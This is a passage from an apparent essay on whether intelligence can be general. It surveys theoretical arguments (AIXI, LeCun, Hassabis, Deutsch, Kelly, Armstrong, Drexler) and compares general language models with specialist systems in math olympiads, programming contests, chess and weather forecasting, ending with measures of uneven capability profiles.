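The agent that learns has the best average by far, but "always right" beats it by a point in the right-door world. The learner loses that point finding out which world it is in, and would lose only one point even over a thousand rounds. So a general agent can do almost as well as a specialist in the specialist's own world if it has time to learn from its mistakes. If the wrong door ended the game, however, the learner would score 10 in one world and 0 in the other, like a specialist, and its generality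 would give it no advantage.

Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about real systems. On a fixed set of benchmarks, a more specialized learning algorithm, such as a large transformer with standard training, may do better than AIXI. AIXI is certain to overtake it eventually as the set of tasks grows broader. However, AIXI is uncomputable, and the most direct ways of approximating it need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each small improvement.

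*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) notes that the formula's score depends on the choice of universal computer, in effect the programming language used to measure complexity. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a translation program, but even 50 extra bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a quadrillion.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. The rules of chess take more than that in any ordinary programming language, so playing chess perfectly would add almost nothing to an agent's score. The same must be true of medicine and law. The formula defines generality precisely, but we can't use it to predict how well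 an AGI would do the tasks people care about.

One response is to average over a smaller class of environments, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out the formula allows. But the result then depends heavily on which class we choose. If the class contains only chess, Stockfish counts as more intelligent than any person. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes that generality has no meaning until we specify a family of tasks, how often each comes up, and what resources the system has. It also proves that an arbitrarily small change in how often tasks come up can make a system no longer qualify as an AGI, but this kind of change can happen with any test that a system barely passes. The paper is still right that generality depends on what we specify, and this applies to people as well as machines.

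### Whether people are general

In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he gave chess as evidence, saying that people are bad at it because they cannot remember enough possible continuations to search through them properly.

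LeCun, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv made the full case in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen. Since an ordinary computer can easily beat him, they conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Tasks that evolution prepared us for, such as moving around and understanding what we see, feel easy, so we underestimate how specialized we are for them.

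Chollet gives some less familiar examples. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. If the only change is to ask for the longest route, they do worse than a program that goes to the farthest remaining point each time. People can also pack shapes together in two dimensions, but they do much worse in three and can't really do it in four. Both the route and packing tasks have plenty of structure.

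Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize somewhat in the tasks it learns from. But he considered brains and today's large AI models to be approximations of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. He argued that such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Carlsen has limited memory and little time to choose a move, but Hassabis thought the chess example missed the most impressive fact, that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

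Goldfeder and colleagues answered that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Even if brains could compute anything in principle, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems in practice, and they feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

This is true, but it is also true of every possible machine. There are about 10^30 ways to fill in a form with 100 yes-or-no questions. A typical function that gives a yes-or-no verdict on each completed form has no pattern, so storing it would take about 10^30 bits, more than all the computers in the world could hold. Nobody has any use for such a function either. If this limit makes people specialized, then any future AI will be specialized too, and the word "specialized" no longer distinguishes a person from a chess engine.

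Carlsen and the longest-route puzzle are better evidence, because machines *can* do those tasks. They show that human ability doesn't extend to some things that are both learnable and useful. Chollet says human intelligence is general in the same limited sense as physical fitness. Human bodies evolved largely for life on the savanna, and they can also climb Everest and swim the Channel, but they can't survive on Venus. This seems a fair description of the facts that LeCun and Hassabis both accept.

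### Whether AI should specialize

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a machine with a fixed amount of energy will do better by spending it on a few tasks than by spreading it over many. Over infinitely many tasks, the share for each would fall to zero. Training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can also cause "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes a network worse at another. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would ever predict those structures as well as a specialized AI.

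The best possible specialist does at least as well at its task as a general system with equal resources. Whatever the general system does to fold proteins, a specialist could do too, and it could also put to use the resources that the general system devotes to other tasks. But this doesn't show how large the gap is, and real developers may give a general model far more computing power and data than anyone would devote to one task.

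The argument about energy also counts the energy for each task separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 tasks all depend on the same basic knowledge, which takes 50 units of energy to learn, and that each task takes one more unit. A hundred specialists would use 5,100 units altogether, while one system that learned everything would use 150. If the tasks had nothing in common, combining them would save no energy. How much energy a general system needs therefore depends on how much its tasks overlap, and the no free lunch theorem rules out such overlap by assumption.

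Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system could recover the advantages of specialization internally. Some large models already send each input to a few specialized parts of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks people can't. They would measure such a system by how quickly it learns. They reject the name AGI more than the idea, since a system that met their standard would easily satisfy Shanahan's definition of AGI.

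On their view, we should expect an AI to be very good at whatever it has specialized in, and less good at other things until it adapts. Hassabis's position suggests that an AI would be good at a wider range of things. Most gaps in its abilities would come from a shortage of time, memory or data, and would shrink as developers supplied more.

### Deutsch and Kelly

The physicist David Deutsch takes the argument from universality further than Hassabis does. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. In his view, an ability to create explanations is either universal or it isn't, so all universal explainers have the same reach, and no AGI could have an idea that people couldn't understand. An AGI could think faster and remember more than we do, but we could use computers to make up the difference.

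Deutsch's view predicts that an AGI's largest advantages over people will come from speed and memory, but these could still give it an enormous lead in practice. A person could follow every step of Stockfish's search, but at one position per second, they would need almost two years without a break to repeat one second of it (60 million positions).

Some of the mathematics of 2026 fits Deutsch's claim. For example, Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood an AI's proof about fast algorithms well enough to simplify and strengthen it. But a few cases can't establish that people could understand everything an AGI might discover, and Deutsch's argument holds only if people can build every kind of explanation.

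The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He considers arguments from universal computation misleading because they ignore time. Two computers may be equivalent given unlimited time, but different hardware is good at different kinds of thinking in real time, so he expects minds that run on silicon to be unlike ours.

Kelly also denies that general-purpose minds exist. He argues that every mind involves trade-offs between abilities, like those engineers make when they design a machine. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is much worse than us at most other things. A mind that tried to do everything would be like a Swiss Army knife, adequate at many tasks but excellent at none. He compares AI with industrial machines, which as a group surpass people at every physical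 feat, although no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He therefore predicts many kinds of AI that exceed us in some respects, but none that exceeds us in all of them.

Kelly's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. Trade-offs limit what a designer can do with a given amount of resources, but a system with more resources can be better at everything. A modern phone does arithmetic better than a 1970s pocket calculator, and does many other things too. Suppose that on some task a person scores 30, a general AI 90 and a specialist AI 100. The general AI is worse than the specialist because of its breadth, as Kelly says it must be, but it is still far better than the person. If the same were true of every task, the general AI would outperform people at all of them. Breadth would keep it below human level only if the resulting loss in performance were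 larger than its other advantages over people.

### A world without general intelligence

In his 2014 post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asks what would follow if generality took a great deal of effort to build. He imagines minds with social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. A mind's power is the product of the three scores, so a serious weakness in one ability greatly reduces that power. He then supposes that three very different minds would take the same effort to build.

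| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The most lopsided mind is the most powerful, even though multiplying the abilities favors balance. Armstrong also has to assume that specialists are hard to combine. If a social specialist and a spatial specialist could pool their best abilities, together they would have abilities of (100, 100, 5) and a power of 50,000. He supposes they get in each other's way and manage only (21, 21, 5), or 2,205, less than the social specialist has alone. In such a world, the most effective AI would have one overwhelming ability and the bare minimum of the others.

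Armstrong offers this as a possibility and says he remains convinced that general intelligence can exist. The result also depends heavily on his numbers. If the same effort could build a balanced mind with 14 in each ability instead of 10, its power would be 2,744 and it would beat the specialist.

In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected that people became chemical engineers and programmers before evolution produced any species specialized for those jobs. He asked why specialists had not already filled these niches if it is so inefficient to build a general mind and let it specialize. Armstrong replied that most animal minds are very specialized, and that a little understanding and planning may help a great deal. He added that people owe much of their power to knowledge that earlier generations accumulated.

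Another commenter suggested that the nearest thing to general intelligence might be the ability to produce specialized skills as needed. This would undermine Armstrong's assumption that specialists are hard to combine. A system that can write a chess program, or download one, doesn't need to be good at chess itself. It could match a specialist at anything software can do, without getting worse at anything else.

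Large language models are also evidence against the idea that every ability needs its own effort. Their translation and programming abilities and their legal knowledge came largely from the same training on text. Armstrong's lopsided AI remains more plausible for abilities that overlap little with the others or that no available tool can supply.

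## General models compared with specialist systems

Theory does not settle how much a general model loses by being broad, but we can compare its results with a specialist's where both have tried the same kind of task. General reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, have overtaken specialists in mathematics olympiads and programming contests. They are still far behind specialists in chess, and they can hardly compete in weather forecasting without help.

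### Mathematics olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialist systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof, which had learned by attempting proofs that a program checked, was used for algebra and number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 was used for geometry. It combined a language model that suggested extra points and lines with a separate program that deduced what followed from them.

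People first had to translate the problems into formal languages that the systems could process. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 then solved four problems, scoring 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, while AlphaProof took up to three days on some of its problems. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

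In the 2025 olympiad, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. The seven-point difference from the 2024 score doesn't mean much, because the problems were different. It matters more that the general models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a translator, and finished within the students' time limit. Neither company published how much computing power its model used.

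These models were general in that they could do many other things, but they had been trained extensively on mathematics. Google DeepMind gave its model extra training on proofs, along with a collection of good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems. OpenAI described its methods as general-purpose. AlphaProof still had one advantage because a computer had checked each of its proofs, while people had to grade the general models' work.

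General models have since solved problems much harder than those in school competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in 2026, scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The research proofs of 2026 are further evidence that breadth has not held these models back in mathematics.

### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a similar contest for programming. Contestants have ten hours for six problems, each divided into subtasks, and may submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI entered a specialist system called o1-ioi in 2024. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares that system with o3, a later general model.

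OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving its general model o1 more training on programming, then adding a contest strategy that engineers designed by hand. For each subtask, the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote 256 test inputs and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. It ranked the groups with a learned measure of quality, subtracting points for failed tests, and submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks. The engineers tuned the penalties by simulating earlier contests.

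The table gives each system's score at the 2024 IOI, where gold required about 360 points out of 600, and its rating on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests.

| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without long reasoning | 808 | – |
| o1 | 1,673 | – |
| o1-ioi, without the contest strategy | 1,807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, with the contest strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
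| o3 | 2,724 | 396 |

The contest strategy clearly helped o1-ioi, but o3 did much better than o1-ioi without it. OpenAI found that o3 had learned some similar tricks in training. For example, it wrote a slow, simple program that was almost certain to be correct, then used it to check the answers of a faster one. OpenAI still did some selection, generating about a thousand programs per problem and submitting the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

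When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit all 10,000 of its programs for each problem, its score rose from 213 to 362, just enough for a gold medal. So the specialist could often write a good program but could not identify it among the others.

OpenAI was comparing special preparation with general progress, since o1-ioi was itself a general model with additions and o3 had far more training than o1. The comparison does not show that specialization is useless, and other developers still find it worthwhile. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues brought gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable general model, to gold level at the 2025 IOI by generating many programs, grouping them by behavior and ranking the groups. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a full program of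 specialized training for the same contest. Special preparation can make a given model better at contests, but a stronger general model may soon overtake it.

### Chess

Results in chess have been different. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had leading language models play 32 games each against engines of various strengths and estimated ratings on the scale used by Lichess, a free chess website. The rating for the network from Leela, an open-source engine that learned by self-play, comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), a news report on the same research.

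| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2,085 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2,838 |
| Leela's network, without search | 2,987 |

Under the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be expected to score between two and three points in a hundred games against Stockfish limited to 3,000 positions per move. This limit is a severe handicap, since Stockfish normally searches that many positions in a few thousandths of a second at most. GPT-5.6 Sol played about as well as Stockfish limited to 100 positions per move, and GPT-5.6 Sol's games often cost more than $15 each.

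Newer models don't seem to have changed this much. The leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* lists GPT-6 Astra at 1,996 after 61 games and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,867 after only 11. These ratings are for slower games, so they aren't exactly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest the level of a good club player rather than a grandmaster. Stockfish at full strength had a rating of 3,652 in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). That rating comes from a list for computers, so subtracting a Lichess rating from it wouldn't give the true gap.

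*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger tournament in which the leading models of February 2026 played 40 games against each opponent, without tools or a list of legal moves. The models were about equal in the opening, but the gaps between them grew later, when they could rely less on memorized moves. The weaker models also attempted more illegal moves as games went on, often leaving their king in check. Some needed more than five retries per game, while Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest, needed fewer than one retry every five games.

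Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless lost money when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had the models play poker. GPT-5.2 won the most, although it had finished well behind both Gemini models at chess. Being good at one strategy game evidently doesn't make a general model equally good at another.

### Weather forecasting

Specialist systems can forecast the weather, a task for which language models are badly equipped. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from 39 years of past weather. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then repeats the process with its own predictions. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and less than a minute on one specialized chip. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. Such systems are now in everyday use, and the European Centre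 for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own since February 2025.

GraphCast divides the globe into about a million points and predicts 227 quantities at each, including temperature, wind and humidity at various heights. Each six-hour step therefore produces about 235 million numbers. A language model writing a hundred numbers per second would need 27 days to write out a single step, even if it could predict every value correctly. It could give a rougher forecast for one city, but it would need a source of information about the rest of the atmosphere.

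General models may contain much more meteorological knowledge than GraphCast, which cannot explain what a cold front is, but that knowledge doesn't let them calculate a forecast. Unless someone builds a general model that handles weather data directly, specialist systems should keep a very large lead over any language model working alone.

### Why the results differ

GPT-6 Astra has nearly perfect scores on a set of research-level mathematics problems, yet many amateurs could compete with it at chess. Few people would have this combination of abilities. Part of the explanation is that people can put mathematical reasoning into words. An olympiad proof is hard to find, but it takes a few pages to write down, and its author can state why each step follows from earlier ones. Language models produce text, and their developers have trained them heavily on this kind of reasoning.

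Chess players can also explain their plans in words, but whether a plan works often depends on checking many variations. Suppose a model writes a hundred words per second and needs ten words to consider a position. The model would take about 28 hours to consider a million positions, which Stockfish does in less than a second.

Programming contests can require just as much calculation, but a computer does it. The model has to work out a method and write it as a program. If the IOI had required contestants to carry out their programs by hand, o3 would probably have done very badly.

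Slow search doesn't explain the whole gap in chess, however. Leela's network reached 2,987 without any search program, 786 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. At that difference, Gemini would score about one point in a hundred games. The network has only 240 million parameters, far fewer than leading language models. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that another chess network that plays without search, built by Google DeepMind, reached 2,895 on Lichess. These networks may look ahead to some extent internally, but they choose moves too quickly to search as Stockfish does. They play well because their developers trained them on enormous numbers of chess positions.

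This suggests that general models are weak at chess largely because nobody has trained them hard enough at it. With similar training, a general model might well reach grandmaster level, but it would still have trouble matching an engine that combines such training with a fast search.

Developers may never see much reason to make general models match specialist systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that users will abandon systems that are too expensive or unreliable for a task for ones that suit it better. Anyone who wants strong chess moves, for example, can already get them from a free program on a phone. A general model's weakness at such a task is better evidence of what companies expect customers to pay for than of the limits of general AI.

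### When a model borrows an ability

All these comparisons concern models working without help from specialist systems. If we connect GPT-6 Astra to Stockfish and tell it to play whatever move the engine recommends, the combined system plays about as well as Stockfish. The model itself has not improved at chess, since it only has to relay positions and moves correctly.

Whether the system's chess ability also belongs to the model depends partly on where a mind ends. In their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind", the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. He looks up a museum's address in his notebook, while other people recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can use it easily and trusts what he has written in it. A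 chess engine that was permanently connected to a model, and whose output the model always accepted, would seem to qualify as part of the model's mind too.

But chess tournament organizers still disqualify a player who consults an engine on a phone, however easily the player uses it and however much they trust it, because the organizers want to know how well the person plays without it. Similarly, whether to count an AI system's tools as part of its abilities depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Counting every tool, as Burnell and colleagues prefer, suits someone who wants to know what the system can do in the world.

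Predicting how the system will do at a new task requires more care. If a tournament changed the rules so that pawns could also move backwards, a strong human player would adapt within a few games. Stockfish would be of little use until somebody rewrote it, and a model that had only been passing on its moves would be left with its own modest chess ability. If the model could rewrite Stockfish, the system would recover because of the model's programming skill. Writing a tool is therefore much better evidence of general ability than using one.

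Queen, a system built by Bhaskar and colleagues, falls between these cases. It combines Leela's network with a small general language model, which reads the network's internal representation of the board and writes out a move with an explanation. The researchers first trained the language model to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. They then trained it on examples of explained moves and improved it over seven rounds. In each round, the model analyzed the positions that its best candidate moves would lead to, and another language model combined these analyses into one explanation. Queen was trained on that explanation if Stockfish's evaluation of its line of play was no worse than before. Queen's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, close to that of the median grandmaster.

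Most of this ability depends on the engine's network. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version that received a written list of the pieces instead, and it lost all 32 of its games. Their method gives any player with that record a rating of 514, so the rating is a poor measure of how badly this version plays. Novaknown's headline applies the figure to the finished Queen, but the test used the version from before the seven rounds.

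Leela's network was not enough on its own either, since a version that had it but skipped the training on questions about the board was also rated 514. The language model had to learn how to use the network's information, and some of that information was lost, since Queen is still 290 points weaker than the network alone. Queen also does more than copy Leela, choosing a different move 54% of the time in positions with at least five nearly equal moves.

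Queen's explanations are worse than its moves. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5.6 Sol rated them 2.76 for using chess concepts correctly, compared with 3.30 for Gemini's and 3.61 for its own. GPT-5.6 Sol may favor its own writing, but that would not explain why it rated Gemini's explanations above Queen's. A system that has borrowed the ability to play well can easily lack the ability to explain its moves. We tend to expect the two abilities together because people who play at grandmaster level can nearly always explain the ideas behind their moves.

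Using specialist tools also has practical limits. The tool has to exist, and the general model has to recognize when to use it and give it the right input. GraphCast's code is public, so an AI agent could run it, but it would first need current data on the whole atmosphere from a weather agency. The general model also repeats the tool's mistakes unless it can detect them. If it played Go by consulting KataGo, KataGo's evaluation would show it winning even as it fell into the same ring-shaped traps, and it would probably lose.

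### General ability as a collection of services

A general system that can borrow abilities from specialist systems might get all of its abilities that way. Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposed that general AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third check the designs for faults. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could extend to tasks that nobody had planned for.

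Drexler thought that people expect a single, person-like AI partly because they confuse learning with competence. In a person, the same brain learns a skill and then uses it. Engineers can separate learning from use, for example by training a chess network in a data center and installing a finished copy that plays well on a phone but no longer learns. An AI industry could therefore keep acquiring new abilities even if none of its products could do so alone.

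In Drexler's proposal, a general AI would be more like an economy of narrow systems than like a person or a chess engine. It could play chess as well as Stockfish and forecast the weather as well as GraphCast, with no loss from combining the systems. The collection might well count as an AGI under a definition that tests what whole systems can do. It would count under Chollet's definition only if the services that develop other services were efficient learners.

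Results from the mathematical olympiads count against one version of this idea, in which every service is a separate narrow system. In 2024 Google DeepMind used one system for geometry and another for algebra and number theory. A year later, a single general model outperformed the pair. General models have also overtaken specialist systems in translation, programming and legal research.

But Drexler's proposal doesn't require each service to run on a different model. A company can use one general model for a thousand limited jobs, starting a fresh copy for each and stopping it when the job is done. Many companies now use language models in much this way. This arrangement keeps the point that mattered most to Drexler, that highly capable AI need not be one agent pursuing its own long-term goals. Developers are also building agents that work for long periods with much less supervision, so limiting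 models to such jobs is a choice developers make.

A collection of services also needs something to coordinate it. Suppose a couple want to hold their wedding outdoors. One service can forecast the weather and another can price a tent, but neither can decide whether a 30% chance of rain justifies the expense, or notice that the bride's grandmother cannot climb the hill to the site. In 2019 it was natural to imagine people, or many more specialized services, doing this work. General models can now do much of it.

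The most likely arrangement for the near future is therefore a general model that calls on specialist systems where they are better or cheaper. Such a system would match the specialists on their own tasks, as long as the model used them properly. Its worst performance would depend mainly on the general model, which would have to handle every task no specialist covered.

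## The uneven abilities of current general models

The weakest abilities of current general models are far below their strongest ones, and researchers have begun to measure how far.

### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to reduce a whole capability profile to one number. They start by comparing the model with a group of people on each task. If x is the model's score, μ is the people's average and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they differ from one another, then the model's z-score is

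z = (x − μ) / σ.

A z-score of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the average person. Scores above 3 count as 3, and scores below −3 count as −3, so that one extreme result doesn't swamp the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores:

J = √[(1/N) × sum over i of (z_i − z̄)²],

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. A model that is two standard deviations better than people at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations worse at everything.

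Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
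| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| AIME z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tests, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. It fell because the newer model improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

Two tests are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate the method. The maximum AIME score of 15 is also a z-score of 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to improve, and part of the apparent smoothing came from this limit. A model with perfect marks on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, because human scores are distributed differently on the two tests.

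Clipping hides much larger peaks. Suppose we gave a chess engine a hundred tasks, and it scored 3 at chess (after clipping) and −3 at the other 99. Its index would be about 0.6, lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, although it is about as uneven as a system can be. A system more than three standard deviations above people at every task would have an index of 0, even if its lead at some tasks was a hundred times its lead at others. The index is therefore best for comparing general models of similar breadth, but we still need the full profile to see where the gaps are.

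### Profiles of actual models

Hendrycks and colleagues measured two OpenAI models on ten abilities. They took the list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 would count as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
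| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten abilities and the same in three. Its profile is slightly less even, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points across the abilities compared with 2.7 for GPT-4. Most of the increase came from memory storage, where the score stayed at zero while other scores rose. Whether models are becoming more even therefore depends partly on which abilities the tests include. The project's website, also by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives scores for only these two models, both now old.

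The ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose would give a somewhat different profile. Their list leaves out speed, for example, because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking, so GPT-5's low speed score would disappear. So far they have published profiles only for invented systems. They say that good tests are still scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), so several of the abilities where we might expect gaps are the hardest to measure.

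Prunty and colleagues profiled real systems, three from Google and three smaller ones from OpenAI, using about 19,500 test questions. They dropped two of their 18 capabilities because the AI models that rated the questions gave conflicting ratings on them, and merged the rest into eight groups. All six systems had very similar profiles. They were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning, reasoning about actions, and keeping track of objects. On a scale where each extra point means handling questions about 2.7 times as difficult, the systems averaged 5.6 for factual knowledge and 0.3 for tracking objects. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from the others mainly in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the runner-up scored 2.37.

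The rating scale could partly explain the similarity between systems. Prunty and colleagues do not assume that a "level 3" question about objects is as hard as one about facts, and they have not yet tested people on the same questions. If the raters consistently underestimated how hard the object questions were, every system would look weak at them.

An uneven profile does most harm on tasks that need several abilities at once. Suppose a task needs language and object tracking, and a system is 5 points above the required level in one and 3 points below it in the other. If strengths made up for weaknesses, we could average the two margins to get +1, which in this kind of statistical model means a 73% chance of success. Prunty and colleagues instead use a rule that gives most of the weight to the weakest ability:

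−log[(e^−5 + e^3) / 2] ≈ −2.3.

This means a success rate of only about 9%. They chose the rule because it recovered the profiles of simulated systems well, and they have not yet checked whether it holds for real tasks. But it fits ordinary experience of work, where a report on the wrong building fails however well it is written.

### Gaps that remained in 2026, and one that closed

Newer tests have found both large gaps in models' abilities and rapid progress in closing them. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 questions about pictures, divided into 17 tasks. People find most of the questions easy, and three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model, got nine questions right, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5, which did very well on reasoning and programming tests, got three right. None of the six models ever gave a correct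 answer on the task that involved counting tangled loops.

By contrast, models have become far better at unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, showed one of the clearest human advantages over AI in 2025. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, while leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track what was happening.

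The software around the model contributed a lot to this. The software company MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup that every developer receives. This is still a large improvement on earlier models, but it leaves a gap between the model alone and people that the whole system no longer has.

Some weaknesses are hard to test for. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI models on his blog, writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He had thought models were past this problem. His judgment rests on his own impressions and other users' reports, but if he is right, an old weakness can return in a newer and otherwise better model.

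### Whether one factor explains the differences

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists describe this with a general factor, a single score that helps predict the results of every test. Language models show the same pattern. In a 2024 paper on observational scaling laws, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models on standard benchmarks. Ryan Burnell and colleagues had earlier analyzed 29 models and found three factors instead, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. The models in both studies were far weaker than those of late 2026.

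It might seem that a strong general factor leaves little room for jaggedness, but the two are compatible. Here are three invented models, with z-scores measured against people:

| | Knowledge | Mathematics | Planning | Vision | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 1.58 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1.58 |
| Model C | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1.58 |

If each of three models scores exactly one point higher than the last on every ability, a single factor explains all the differences between them. But the three are equally uneven, and the factor doesn't explain why each is better at knowledge than at vision. The six systems profiled by Prunty and colleagues roughly fit this pattern, with larger differences between abilities than between systems.

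A general factor also doesn't prove that models have one underlying ability. Spending more on training tends to make a model better at most things, which would produce the same correlations even if the abilities had nothing else in common.

Models with similar overall strengths and weaknesses can still fail on different questions. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested three models on 615 questions from business cases. Taking the best of the three answers to each question gives an average score of 92.8%, which is 4.5 percentage points above the best single model. Only 6.2% of the individual marking criteria were missed by all three models. These figures probably overstate how much the models complement each other, since the best of three attempts by the *same* model would also beat its average. But they suggest that many of the remaining errors on this kind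 of work are not fixed limits that every model shares.

### Moravec's paradox

Computers have long been weak at dealing with objects. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving have evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and need a great deal of computation, though we use them without effort. In his view, abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we are not very good at it.

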